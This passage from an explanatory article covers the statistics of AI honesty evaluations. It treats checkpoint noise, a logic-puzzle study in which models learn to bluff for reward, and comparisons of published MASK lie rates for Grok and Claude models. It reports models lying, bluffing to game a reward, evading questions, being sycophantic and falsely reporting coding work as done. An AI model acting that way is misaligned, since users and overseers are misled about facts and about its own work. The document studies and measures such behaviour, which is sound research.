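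Tukey's range test corrects for this search. It sets the threshold so that the largest gap among the ten checkpoints exceeds it only 5% of the time when nothing has changed. For separate sets of 200 scenarios, this raises the gap needed for significance from 7.0 points to 11.3. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, gives 11.6 points for all 45 pairs. If the developer had planned to compare only the nine pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, the Bonferroni threshold would be 9.9 points.

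Comparisons with the same first checkpoint have correlated errors because they all share the noise in its score, so they don't independently confirm a change. Suppose a developer finds that nine later checkpoints all score lower than the first. This happens whenever the first score is the highest of the ten, which has a one-in-ten chance even if there is no underlying change.

Some errors affect only part of a series. If a developer changes the grader after the fifth checkpoint and the new one raises every later score by three points, the fitted line rises by 4.1 points in total. That trend would be significant on a shared set with 13% changed verdicts. Regrading all the stored responses with one grader removes the jump. A grader whose error rates drift with the model's style is harder to deal with, as described earlier, because the drift can look exactly like a trend.

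### Variation from the training itself

Not every change in a model's true score is a real improvement or decline, because training also pushes a model back and forth between neighbouring steps. Each update depends on a small batch of examples, and the next batch may partly undo it. Two runs with the same settings also produce different models if they start from different random weights or use the data in a different order. Testing on more scenarios measures this variation more accurately but does not reduce it.

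In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured this variation on 30 benchmarks. They trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten, and evaluated about 3,200 checkpoints from these runs. For each benchmark, they compared how much scores varied across starting weights, across data orders, from step to step over a whole run, and among the last checkpoints of one run.

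The last of these is by far the easiest to measure, since it needs no extra training. Across benchmarks, it predicted the other three well, with R² values of 0.82 for starting weights, 0.86 for data order and 0.95 for variation over the whole run. Heineman and colleagues therefore define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the final checkpoints' scores, divided by their average. *Signal and Noise*, a summary by Ai2, the non-profit institute that carried out the work, distinguishes this noise from the standard error due to sample size, which most earlier work on benchmark noise had studied.

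The last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model scored within 1.7 points of each other on ARC Challenge, a science quiz. If the fluctuations are roughly independent and bell-shaped, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Benchmarks rank differently by noise between checkpoints than by sampling noise. Heineman and colleagues single out BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, as having little sampling noise but large swings between checkpoints.

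They also tested a remedy, averaging the scores of the last several checkpoints instead of relying on the final one. Ai2 chooses training data partly by comparing small models, so they measured how often small models ranked pairs of datasets in the same order as larger models did. Averaging checkpoints raised this agreement from 68.9% to 71.3% for the mean score across all 30 benchmarks. Averaging helps most when the fluctuations from one checkpoint to the next are independent. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, averaging nine checkpoints reduces the noise only about as much as averaging three independent ones.

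All 30 benchmarks measure knowledge, mathematics or coding. The methods also apply to honesty scores, but the numerical results may not, particularly when training directly rewards or punishes lying.

### Honesty scores from three training runs

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports honesty scores from within single training runs. The main task is a logic puzzle in which a language model with three billion parameters receives some facts and rules and has to say whether a given conclusion follows. If it doesn't follow, the honest answer is "underivable", with a list of everything that does follow as evidence. The reward deliberately leaves room for bluffing, since the answer "derivable" receives 0.6 even without a valid proof. In the runs considered here, a correct "underivable" with a valid list receives 0.831. The starting model produces a valid list 77% of the time, so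 an honest attempt earns 0.64 on average, slightly more than a bluff.

The honesty score is the share of 400 held-out underivable puzzles on which the model answers "underivable". The task is artificial and a wrong answer could be an error instead of a bluff, although for a simpler version of the puzzle the paper has evidence that models which had collapsed into bluffing still represented the right answer internally. Three runs started from the same model, which scored 96.5%, and differed only in the order of the training data. Every 20 steps, each run was at the following score, in percent:

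| Step | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 84 | 82 | 75 | 74 | 88 | 85 | 70 | 78 |
| Run 2 | 87 | 67 | 69 | 85 | 91 | 84 | 76 | 82 |
| Run 3 | 88 | 80 | 86 | 84 | 83 | 85 | 86 | 82 |

The models answered with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, so testing a checkpoint twice should give the same verdicts. The scores are therefore nearly exact for these 400 puzzles, and every change in score reflects a real change in the model's answers. It is uncertain whether the changes would also appear on other puzzles of the same kind.

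Cochran's Q requires the verdicts on individual puzzles, which Bottman and Oblomkov plan to release with a later version. The chi-square test for separate scenarios requires only the scores. It is probably too conservative here, because the checkpoints answered the same puzzles and likely bluffed on many of the same ones. The 5% threshold for eight scores is 14.1.

| | χ² | Fitted change from step 20 to 160, sampling noise only | Same change, with the scatter around the line |
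|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 67 | −4.8 ± 4.3 points | −4.8 ± 17 points |
| Run 2 | 131 | +5.1 ± 4.2 | +5.1 ± 24 |
| Run 3 | 13.7 | −1.3 ± 3.9 | −1.3 ± 7 |

In the first two runs, the swings are far too large to be sampling noise. The third run falls just short of the threshold, with a p-value of about 0.06. But if 13% of verdicts differ between an average pair of its checkpoints, Q would be 28 and the p-value about 0.0002. So the model was probably changing in the third run too, though by much less.

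A trend test can mislead when it leaves out the variation from training. With an interval based on sampling noise alone, run 1 shows a significant decline in honesty and run 2 a significant improvement, although both used the same model, reward and settings. The last column instead bases the standard error on how far the scores fall from the fitted line, which includes both the swings between checkpoints and sampling noise. It uses a multiplier of 2.45 instead of 1.96 because eight scores give only a rough estimate of that distance. With these intervals, none of the three trends is close to significant. The intervals may still be too narrow, because they treat the swings as independent, but run 2 has two low scores in a row.

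Developers should therefore use the scatter around the line to judge whether honesty is drifting during training. The interval from sampling noise alone shows only whether the line through these particular checkpoints would still slope if the test had used other scenarios.

A straight line also describes many series poorly. In another run on an easier version of the puzzle, with a reward that slightly favoured bluffing, the scores at the eight evaluations were 88, 47, 30, 43, 82, 80, 82 and 85%. Comparing the first and last scores gives a fall of three points, while the fitted line gives a rise of 29. Neither shows the collapse in the first 60 steps or the recovery by step 100. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the recovery to the model's improving skill. As its refutations became valid more often, honest attempts began to earn more reward than bluffs.

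The test for any difference detects a dip of this kind. The tester can also split the test's chi-square value into a part explained by the line, with one degree of freedom, and a remainder, with k − 2. A large remainder means that the line doesn't fit. The tester can then fit a curve, or compare the averages before and after an event such as a change in the reward. The event has to be known beforehand, because searching the series for the step where a break fits best involves many comparisons, and the ordinary threshold no longer applies.

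### Why one run says little about a training method

A developer who tests enough scenarios can be sure that a particular model became more honest between two steps of a run. To claim that the training method improves honesty, the developer also has to know what would happen in another run, because one run is only one observation of the method, however many scenarios and checkpoints it includes.

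Repeated runs on the logic puzzles can differ widely. Bottman and Oblomkov trained four runs with the reward that slightly favoured bluffing. At step 80, the runs scored 43%, 6%, 71% and 72% for honesty, although the standard error from the 400 puzzles is at most 2.5 points. At step 160, they scored 85%, 68%, 78% and 83%. A researcher who had only the second run and stopped it at step 80 would have concluded that this reward destroys honesty. Even runs with the same seed do not always match exactly. When Bottman and Oblomkov repeated one run on a second computing cluster with the same code and data, its score at step 20 was 89% instead of 85%.

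This variation affects comparisons between methods. Suppose the true honesty scores of runs trained with the same method have a standard deviation of three points. If a developer trains one run with each of two equally good methods, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 3, or 4.2 points, even without sampling noise. A gap would have to exceed 8.3 points to be significant, and adding scenarios would not lower this threshold. With five runs of each method, a gap of about 4.4 points would be enough.

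To analyse several runs, one reduces each to a single number and treats those numbers as the data. For the three runs in the table, the fitted changes of −4.8, +5.1 and −1.3 points average −0.4, with a 95% interval of ±12.5 points, which is wide because it comes from only three values. But the same runs do show that honesty fell from its starting level. The final scores are 18.5, 14.5 and 14.5 points below the initial 96.5%, an average fall of 15.8 ± 5.7 points. Three runs are enough to detect this fall because it is large compared with the differences between them. All three began with the same weights, so this result covers different data orders from one starting model.

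Attributing a change to one part of the method still requires a control group. Bottman and Oblomkov's control was a "lottery" that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start but no benefit for getting better at the task. In four pairs of runs with the reward that slightly favoured bluffing, the runs with a real check ended at 68% to 85% honesty, and all four lottery runs ended at 1% or below. Across nine such pairs with different rewards, five of the checked runs and none of the lottery runs still scored at least 60% at the end. The paper's significance test treats each run as one observation and gives a one-sided p-value of 0.015.

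Claims based on a single run sometimes fail when someone repeats the work. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training language models on small budgets, Verma (2026) describes retracting a claim that a compressed number format caused no loss of quality. The claim rested on one seed and failed a check against the variation between seeds.

### Picking the best checkpoint

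Developers often release the checkpoint with the best test score instead of the last one. The published score is then too high on average, because choosing the best score favors checkpoints whose scores were raised by noise. In the invented flat series, the best score was 88.5%, which was 3.5 points too high, and selecting that checkpoint would not have improved honesty because all ten were equally honest.

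When checkpoints really differ, choosing the best score does help, but by less than the score suggests. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true scores and σ the standard error of each measured score. If both follow a bell curve, a checkpoint that scores d points above the average has an expected true advantage of

d × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With τ = 2 points and separate sets of 200 scenarios, the best of ten scores is about 5.0 points above average. Only 1.9 of those points are a real advantage and 3.0 are luck (figures are rounded), but choosing the top-scoring checkpoint is still better than choosing at random.

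The formula gives different corrections for two similar peaks on the logic puzzles. Run 2 reached 91% at step 100, nearly 11 points above its average. Its swings were so much larger than sampling noise that the expected true score is still about 90%. Run 3's peak of 88% shrinks to about 86%, because sampling noise could account for half the variance in its scores. Both corrections treat the eight tests as independent. Run 2's peak was thus real but temporary, and a developer could have kept that model by saving the checkpoint. Publishing the checkpoint's score as the result of the training method would be misleading, because the same run was at 76% forty steps later.

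Small tests make the inflation much worse. Verma trained a model to answer questions by searching for information, and at first chose checkpoints by their scores on about 36 questions per dataset. The chosen checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions. On 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, or 11 and 7 points lower. Some neighbouring checkpoints also changed order, but the version of the training method that looked best on the small test was still the best on the larger one.

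The standard error of a score on 36 questions is about eight points here, so chance is enough to explain falls of this size. If ten equally good checkpoints had each answered a separate set of 36 questions, the best score would have been about 12 points too high on average. But selecting the best score may not be the whole cause. Two evaluations of the same model, both with 500 questions per dataset, gave overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not resolved the disagreement but lists possible causes, such as differences in the question file, the method of extracting answers, or the state of the search tool. A similar unnoticed difference could also have contributed to the fall from the score on the smaller test. These results concern factual accuracy, but the arithmetic is the same for an honesty score.

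The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of scenarios and measure it on another. For each method it compares, *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer's command line, selects the checkpoint with the highest success rate on validation tasks, then reports that checkpoint's results on a separate benchmark. The paper also notes that measuring the variation between trained models would require separate training runs, not just new test tasks.

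Repeating the test on the same scenarios removes the luck in the responses, but a checkpoint may also have won because the set happened to miss its few remaining weak spots. That advantage recurs on every repetition and disappears only with new scenarios. A developer with 1,000 scenarios could select a checkpoint on 500 and report its score on the other 500, with a half-width of about 3.1 points at a score of 85%.

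The score on the second set is unbiased only if that set plays no part in choosing the checkpoint. If the developer tests each of the five best candidates on a separate fresh set of 500 and publishes the highest score, that score will again be inflated. For five equally honest checkpoints with a true score of 85%, the inflation would be about 1.9 points.

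## Published scores from xAI and Anthropic

xAI published lie rates for several Grok models between August 2025 and August 2026, including the five releases below, one of which has two configurations.

| Model | Date of card | Lie rate | Test | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK | 1,000 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | MASK | 1,000 |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | 46% | MASK | 1,000 |
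| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | "Modified version" of MASK | Not reported |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified | Not reported |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified | Not reported |

On a chart, the lying rate would appear to rise slightly, fall by almost half, and then drop to nearly zero. xAI does not report confidence intervals for these rates or how many times it ran each scenario.

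### From Grok 4 to Grok 4.1

The first two cards describe the same test. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and the Grok 4.1 card both use 1,000 MASK scenarios and the original scoring rule. If the scenarios are independent and xAI ran each one once, the standard error of the difference between 43% and 49% is

√((0.43 × 0.57 + 0.49 × 0.51) / 1,000) = 2.2 points.

The six-point rise for Grok 4.1 Thinking, which reasons before it responds, is 2.7 standard errors (p = 0.007). The three-point rise for the Non-Thinking configuration is 1.35 standard errors (p = 0.18). xAI rounds its rates to whole percentages, so the six-point gap could be between five and seven points, but even five points would be significant.

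Both models faced the same scenarios, so xAI could make a paired comparison from the individual verdicts. A six-point rise is a net change of 60 verdicts, which would be significant under McNemar's test even if the two models' verdicts differed in 90% of scenarios. A three-point rise is a net change of 30, which is significant only if fewer than about 23% of verdicts differ. If response noise is similar to the earlier estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two runs of one model with a lie rate near 45% would differ in about 13% of scenarios. The share for two different models is probably higher, but it could be above or below 23%. The Non-Thinking configuration may therefore also have lied more than Grok 4, but the published figures are not enough to determine this.

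The evidence would be weaker if the scenarios were related. In the unpaired comparison, a design effect of 1.9 is enough to make the six-point rise non-significant. Groups of five scenarios with a within-group correlation of about 0.22 would produce that design effect.

xAI also writes in the Grok 4.1 card that training the model to be honest lowers the rate at which it lies. This doesn't contradict the higher published rate. The statement compares Grok 4.1 with a version of itself that lacked the honesty training, while the published rates compare it with Grok 4. Without the training, Grok 4.1 might have lied in 60% of scenarios. But the card gives no score for the untrained version, so a reader can't tell whether the training removed ten percentage points of lying or one.

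The same thing happens elsewhere in these cards. xAI reports that training also made Grok 4.1 less sycophantic, or less inclined to adopt a user's mistaken answer, but the published sycophancy rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% and 23% for the two configurations of Grok 4.1. For Grok 4, xAI relied on a system prompt instruction to be honest. A system prompt is text the developer places before every conversation. According to the card, the instruction sharply reduced deception, but xAI again published no score without it.

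xAI could support the claim about honesty training by running a checkpoint from before the training on the same 1,000 scenarios. If 13% of the verdicts differed, a fall of 2.2 points would be significant. Even then, the result would apply to one training run, and the checkpoints would have to differ in nothing except the honesty training.

### The one-in-two release criterion

xAI (2025) set a condition for releasing models in its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025: the lie rate on MASK had to be below one in two. The framework doesn't specify how many scenarios or runs the measurement needs, or how confident xAI has to be that the true rate is below the limit.

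Grok 4.1 Thinking passed with 49%. With 1,000 independent scenarios, the 95% interval runs from 45.9% to 52.1%, so the true rate could be above the 50% limit. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score 49% or lower in about 27% of tests. The evidence that Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking is below the limit is stronger, since its interval ends at 49.1%.

Response noise matters even if the criterion refers only to MASK's own scenarios, which would make scenario noise irrelevant. If Grok 4.1 Thinking has the same share of response noise as estimated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the interval for these scenarios alone is 49% ± 1.6 points, which also includes 50%. About one rerun in five would then score 50% or higher, and the same model would fail the criterion.

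A stricter rule would require a one-sided 95% upper limit below 50%. With 1,000 scenarios, that means a measured rate of about 47.4% or lower. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking would pass, but Grok 4.1 Thinking would not.

Noise played no part in xAI's decision to release Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, reports that xAI announced the model a week after publishing the framework. The model's lie rate was 71.9%, about 14 standard errors above the limit if xAI used the same 1,000 scenarios. The model card, as the post quotes it, argued that this was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. According to the post, xAI did not directly acknowledge breaking its own criterion.

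xAI (2025) repeated the criterion word for word in the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework of December 2025. It was therefore still in force when xAI published the Grok 4.20 card in April 2026. The next version of the framework, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, does not mention MASK and sets no numerical limit on lying. It describes a general process in which xAI reviews risk tiers and adds a safety margin before accepting a risk. The old criterion could have used a margin, but without a number nobody outside the company can check whether a model stayed within it.

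Two weeks later, xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 described the lie rate as an indicator for release, not a pass/fail result. By then the old 50% limit would have meant little, because lie rates on the new test were so low that even Grok 4.6's is about 1.9%.

### Grok 4.20 and the modified dataset

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) compares a lie rate of 27% with Grok 4's 43% and calls the new model significantly more honest. The gap is far larger than sampling noise. With 1,000 scenarios for each model it would be 7.6 standard errors, and about 67 scenarios each would be enough for significance.

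xAI measured the 27% on what it calls a modified version of MASK, but it doesn't describe the modification. Removing scenarios could by itself produce a fall this large. Grok 4 lied in about 430 of the original 1,000 scenarios. If xAI had removed 219 of those 430 and kept everything else, Grok 4's own rate would have dropped to 27%. Reclassifying 160 of its lies as something else would have had the same effect. There is no evidence that xAI did either, but the card doesn't rule them out.

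The 43% in the comparison could come from either version of the test. It matches the figure in the two earlier cards, so xAI may have copied it from the original test, or it may have rerun Grok 4 on the modified one and got the same rounded result. Even on an unchanged dataset, with response noise like that estimated for Claude, a rerun would give the same whole percentage only about a third of the time. A copied figure is therefore more likely, though xAI did update some of Grok 4's other results, such as its accuracy on a virology test, which is 60% in the earlier cards and 55% in this one. If the 43% is from the original test, the comparison reflects changes in both the model and the test.

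The choice of baseline also makes the improvement look smaller. The fall would be 22 points if measured from Grok 4.1 Thinking. The card omits Grok 4.1 from the MASK comparison, although it includes that model in a separate audit of harmful behaviour. The omission hides the rise between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, so a reader who had only this card would see two scores that suggest steady improvement.

xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 may be more honest because it follows instructions better. This explanation is hard to assess without knowing the modification. The card notes that MASK replaces the system prompt, and in the separate audit, better instruction-following had a cost: when the system prompt encouraged misuse, the share of responses that broke the rules rose from 16% for Grok 4 to 32%. A model that obeys its system prompt more closely could lie more or less on MASK, depending on what the prompt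 asks for.

The published score also covers only one of Grok 4.20's two modes. In its multi-agent mode, several copies of the model work together, each with its own instructions. xAI did not report a MASK result for that mode because the test's system prompts interfere with those instructions.

xAI evaluated the safety of Grok 4.20 throughout its training but mostly reports results for the final checkpoint. If those evaluations included MASK, xAI has a score series from within a single run, all on one version of the test. Publishing it would show how much the lie rate fluctuates between neighbouring checkpoints, which no comparison of two releases can show.

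### What MASK-Rectified leaves out

The lie rate fell from 27% for Grok 4.20 to 0.67% for Grok 4.5. A drop that large would be statistically significant with about a dozen scenarios per model. But the scoring rule had changed again, and MASK-Rectified exempts obvious role-play if the model is aware of it.

This exemption could cover much of the test, because many MASK prompts give the model a role, such as an assistant writing emails for a company founder. If 97.5% of Grok 4.20's recorded lies had been obvious role-play, the new rule alone would have reduced its rate from 27% to 0.67%. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the share was realistically that high. The fall therefore can't be assumed to show an improvement in honesty, although some of it may.

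There is a reasonable argument for exempting role-play, because Ren and colleagues define a lie as requiring the intention that someone take the statement as true, and an actor reading a script has no such intention. A false statement in a company's email is different, since its recipients will probably believe it whether or not the model was playing an assistant. The result depends on how the grader separates role-play from lying, but xAI doesn't describe the instructions it gave the grader or report how often people agree with the grader's decisions. Identifying role-play also requires judging the whole response, which is the kind of judgement that Ren and colleagues avoided giving to their grader.

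xAI could separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the model without any new test runs, by applying both rules to the stored responses of both models. This would give four lie rates. The difference between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 under either rule would measure the change in the model, and the difference between the two rules for one model would measure the effect of the exemption. If xAI has changed the scenarios as well, it would need to run one of the models again.

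A reader can easily miss the change of test, because the Grok 4.5 card's summary of the model's behaviour describes the 0.67% as a result under "adversarial MASK conditions". The name MASK-Rectified appears only in the subsection on the result, where a footnote explains the exemption.

### From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6

xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 puts the two latest models side by side on MASK-Rectified, at 0.67% and 1.90%. Here the test has the same name and the same stated rule, and the lie rate nearly tripled. Whether the rise exceeds sampling noise depends on the missing number of scenarios.

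| | 1,000 scenarios | 300 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate number of lies | 7 and 19 | 2 and 6 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.50 points | 0.92 points |
| Difference in standard errors | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Exact p-value, no scenario in which both models lied | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Exact p-value, Grok 4.6 lied wherever Grok 4.5 did | 0.0005 | 0.125 |

Under the unpaired formula, the rise becomes significant at about 640 scenarios. The formula's bell-curve approximation is rough with so few lies, so the last two rows use the exact version of McNemar's test, covering the smallest and largest possible overlap between the models' lies. The rise is significant at both extremes with 1,000 scenarios and at neither with 300.

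The percentages give some information about the number of scenarios. In 1,000 scenarios with one run each, a rate of 0.67% would mean 6.7 lies, which is impossible. If xAI ran the same number of scenarios once for each model, the smallest number that produces both 0.67% and 1.90% is 893, with 6 and 17 lies. With several runs per scenario, other numbers are possible. For example, 20 and 57 lies in 3,000 responses also give the published rates, and those responses could come from 1,000 scenarios run three times each or 300 scenarios run ten times each.

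The benefit of repeated runs depends on how the lies are spread over the scenarios, as with Gray Swan's 25 scenarios. If the lies are spread evenly, the rise is 4.2 standard errors in 3,000 responses. If each model either always or never lies in a given scenario, the table's second and third rows still apply. A test with 1,000 scenarios would show a rise in either case, but one with 300 would show it only if the lies were spread widely enough.

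At such low lie rates, a small change in the grader's behaviour could also account for the whole difference. The published gap would appear without any change in lying if the grader's rate of wrongly marking honest responses as lies were 1.2 percentage points higher for Grok 4.6 than for Grok 4.5. People could check this quickly by reading the marked responses. On a test with 1,000 scenarios, there would be about 26 if xAI ran each scenario once, or 77 if it ran each three times.

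### The correction of 17 August

xAI first published the Grok 4.6 card on 12 August 2026 and revised it five days later. The changelog lists MASK among four evaluations with corrected results, but gives neither the earlier value nor the cause of the error. The 0.67% for Grok 4.5 is the same as in that model's own card, so the correction presumably affected Grok 4.6.

A benchmark aggregator has listed 3.80% for Grok 4.6, exactly twice the corrected rate. Whether the original card gave this figure is unconfirmed. If it did, the correction affected the comparison more than the choice between 300 and 1,000 scenarios, because a rise from 0.67% to 3.80% would have been 2.6 standard errors even with 300. A reader comparing the scores on 12 August would then have reached a different conclusion from one comparing them a week later.

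Mistakes in publishing a result can be much larger than sampling noise, and standard errors do not cover them. The first version of xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 reported a score of 85.3% on DeepSearchQA, a test of answering questions through web searches. The revision of 20 July reported 38.4%. The revised DeepSearchQA results for Grok 4.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 are identical to the card's results for those models on RelBench, a test of predictions from databases, so somebody probably copied them into the wrong chart. The lie rate on MASK-Rectified was 0.67% in both versions.

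Anthropic has handled at least one correction more openly than xAI. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives both values when it corrects a score on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, from 70.7% to 70.6%. Readers can see that the change is too small to matter, and xAI could have given them the same information in one line.

### Scores for Anthropic's models

Second-hand sources report MASK honesty scores of 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, which correspond to lie rates of 9.7% and 4.6%. The 5.1-point gap would exceed sampling noise with about 195 independent scenarios per model, and with 500 it would be 3.1 standard errors. The usual MASK sets are all large enough to detect a gap of this size. The comparison is still provisional, because the scores may have been copied incorrectly and it is unclear whether both come from the same set, scoring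 rule and grader.

Scale Labs' leaderboard offers a cleaner comparison because it tests every model on the same 500 held-out scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.33% ± 2.29 and Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) scores 87.87% ± 3.76. The 7.5-point gap is beyond sampling noise whether the standard error comes from the published intervals (3.3 standard errors) or from the formula for one run of 500 independent scenarios (4.3).

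For Claude Opus 4 (Thinking), that formula gives about ± 2.9 points, less than the published ± 3.76. The uneven widths of the published intervals suggest that they come from a few repeated runs. If so, the extra width could come from the multiplier, which is 4.3 for three runs instead of 1.96. With so few runs, the estimate of the spread between runs is also very uncertain, so a wide interval on the leaderboard does not necessarily mean that a model behaves less consistently.

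Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, scored 73.4% on all 1,500 scenarios in the original MASK paper. The rise to Claude Sonnet 4's 95.33% is almost 15 standard errors. The different scenario sets are unlikely to explain it. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also scored 95.33% on the 500 held-out scenarios, it would have needed to score 62.4% on the 1,000 public ones to average 73.4% overall. A 33-point gap between the two sets is implausible because both came from the same collection process. A change in the grader or in the models' settings could still have contributed to the rise.

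xAI has published an honesty score for an Anthropic model as well. Its internal test FalseClaimBench checks whether a coding agent reports work that it never did. The first version of the Grok 4.5 card gives 84.0% for Grok 4.5, 65.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 59.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 38.0% for GLM 5.2, with higher scores for more truthful reports. The revised card drops GPT-5.5 from the comparison without explanation, and the Grok 4.6 card doesn't include the test at all, so there is no second score to compare.

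The number of tasks is again missing, but all four scores are whole percentages. If each task was run once, a score of 59.0% requires a multiple of 100 tasks, unless xAI rounded the scores. With 100 tasks, the Wilson intervals are 75.6% to 89.9% for Grok 4.5 and 49.2% to 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. The gap between these two models is 4.1 standard errors, while the six-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 is 0.9 standard errors.

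FalseClaimBench compares an agent's report with the actual state of its workspace, so an agent that mistakenly reports a bug as fixed loses points just as one that lies about it does. On this benchmark, 16% of Grok 4.5's results were not fully truthful, while its lie rate on MASK-Rectified was 0.67%. The two figures are compatible because the tests use different tasks and define failure differently.

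The final table gives all scores as lie rates, converted from honesty scores where necessary. Where the number of scenarios is unknown, the table shows how many independent scenarios per model would be needed for a difference to be significant.

| Comparison | Lie rates | Beyond sampling noise? | Same test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 Thinking | 43% to 49% | Yes, if the scenarios are independent | Yes |
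| Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 43% to 46% | Not in an unpaired test; a paired test might show a difference | Yes |
| Grok 4 to Grok 4.20 | 43% to 27% | Yes, with about 67 scenarios or more | No, xAI modified the dataset |
| Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.5 | 27% to 0.67% | Yes, with about 12 or more | No, the new rule exempts obvious role-play |
| Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 | 0.67% to 1.90% | Only with about 640 or more | Same name and stated rule |
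| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.6% to 4.7% | Yes | Same kind of scenarios, different sets |
| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) and Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1% and 4.7% | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, second-hand | 9.7% to 4.6% | Yes, with about 195 or more | Unknown |

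## What a real change in score shows about honesty

Suppose a new checkpoint scores ten points higher than the last one on the same 500 scenarios, with the same scoring rule and grader. That gap is too large to be sampling noise, so the new checkpoint gives fewer responses that count as lies. But a response counts as a lie only if it contradicts a recorded belief, so the score rises when the model tells the truth and also when it dodges the question or has no stable belief to contradict. The model may also have learned how to behave on this kind of test and still lie elsewhere.

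### Evasion

| | Honest | Neither | Lie | Honesty score | Honest / (honest + lie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% | 53.3% |
| New checkpoint | 28% | 47% | 25% | 75% | 52.8% |

With 500 scenarios, the ten-point rise in this invented example is 3.5 standard errors in an unpaired comparison. The share of honest answers fell by 12 points (4.0 standard errors). Both changes are real. In the simplest case, 50 lies and 60 honest answers turned into evasions. Training that rewards caution could cause this. The speechwriter from the first section would learn to praise food assistance and leave out the poverty rate, whether or not it would otherwise have lied about the rate.

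A reader of the MASK announcement proposed the score in the last column, which leaves out every scenario that ended as neither honest nor a lie. This score hardly changes here, but using it changes the ranking in the 2025 results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from eighth under the original rule, behind seven models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, to first with 64%. Llama 2 7B is second with 56%.

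The MASK team replied that they considered both rules valid, and there is a good case for theirs. A model that always evades tells no outright lies, and a lie rate should reflect that. The reader's score ignores how often a model lies, so a model that gives one honest answer and one lie in 100 scenarios scores 50%, the same as a model that gives fifty of each. It also drops different scenarios for each checkpoint. In the example, it compares 375 scenarios with 265, and the half-point difference has a margin of error of about eight points. A refusal is also sometimes the best response. One of MASK's six scenario types asks for disinformation, and most developers would be happy with a model that declined.

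The makers also acknowledged the weakness that a response that misleads by omission counts as an evasion, although it can deceive the reader as effectively as a false statement.

A single score can't show all of this, so a developer should publish the shares of honest answers, lies and evasions, and preferably how many scenarios moved between each pair of outcomes and in which direction. If lies mostly became honest answers, the model is more honest on this test. If they became evasions, someone has to read a sample to separate open refusals from misleading omissions. The tester can also continue the scenario with a direct question, such as whether the poverty rate was above 5%. The evasion is much less worrying if the model then tells the truth than if it lies.

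The three shares would also show what a paper means by "honesty". Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, tried to make models more honest by adding a vector to their internal activations during text generation. Their unmodified Llama 3.1 8B scored 20.8% on MASK. Ren and colleagues give that model 18.8% honest answers and an honesty score of 76.5%, so Góral and colleagues apparently counted only honest answers. If so, evasion can't explain the rise to 38.0% that they report. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes its MASK score as the fraction of honest answers, but it apparently counted evasions as honest too. Its unmodified Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.6%, and the 2025 figures for that model are 24.7% honest answers and an honesty score of 55.1%. Some of the rise to 81.2%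 under the paper's best method may therefore be evasion.

### Beliefs that come and go

MASK never counts a model as lying about a fact on which it has no consistent belief. For example, a model might lie in 30% of the scenarios where it has a consistent belief, at both an early and a later checkpoint. If the early checkpoint has such beliefs in half the scenarios, its lie rate is 15% and its score is 85%. If the later checkpoint has learned more and has them in 90% of scenarios, its lie rate is 27% and its score is 73%. The score falls by 12 points even though the model is no more likely to contradict its beliefs.

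Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass MASK's consistency checks more often. This matters for their best-known result, a rank correlation of −0.60 between training compute and honesty score. They were concerned that small models might score well only because they had no beliefs, so they repeated the analysis without the "no belief" cases. The correlation was weaker but still negative. It disappeared when they also ran each prompt ten times and counted the model as lying on that prompt if it lied on any run. When they announced the benchmark, they said they were confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

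Data from 27 models can't support much more than that. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.80 to −0.27, and the calculation treats the models as independent although they come from only five families. Developers also fine-tune models of different sizes differently. Ren and colleagues think high honesty scores probably come more from design decisions and fine-tuning than from capabilities acquired in pre-training.

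A single family gives a cleaner view. These are their results for Qwen 2.5, a series of open models from Alibaba, with the last three columns calculated from the first two:

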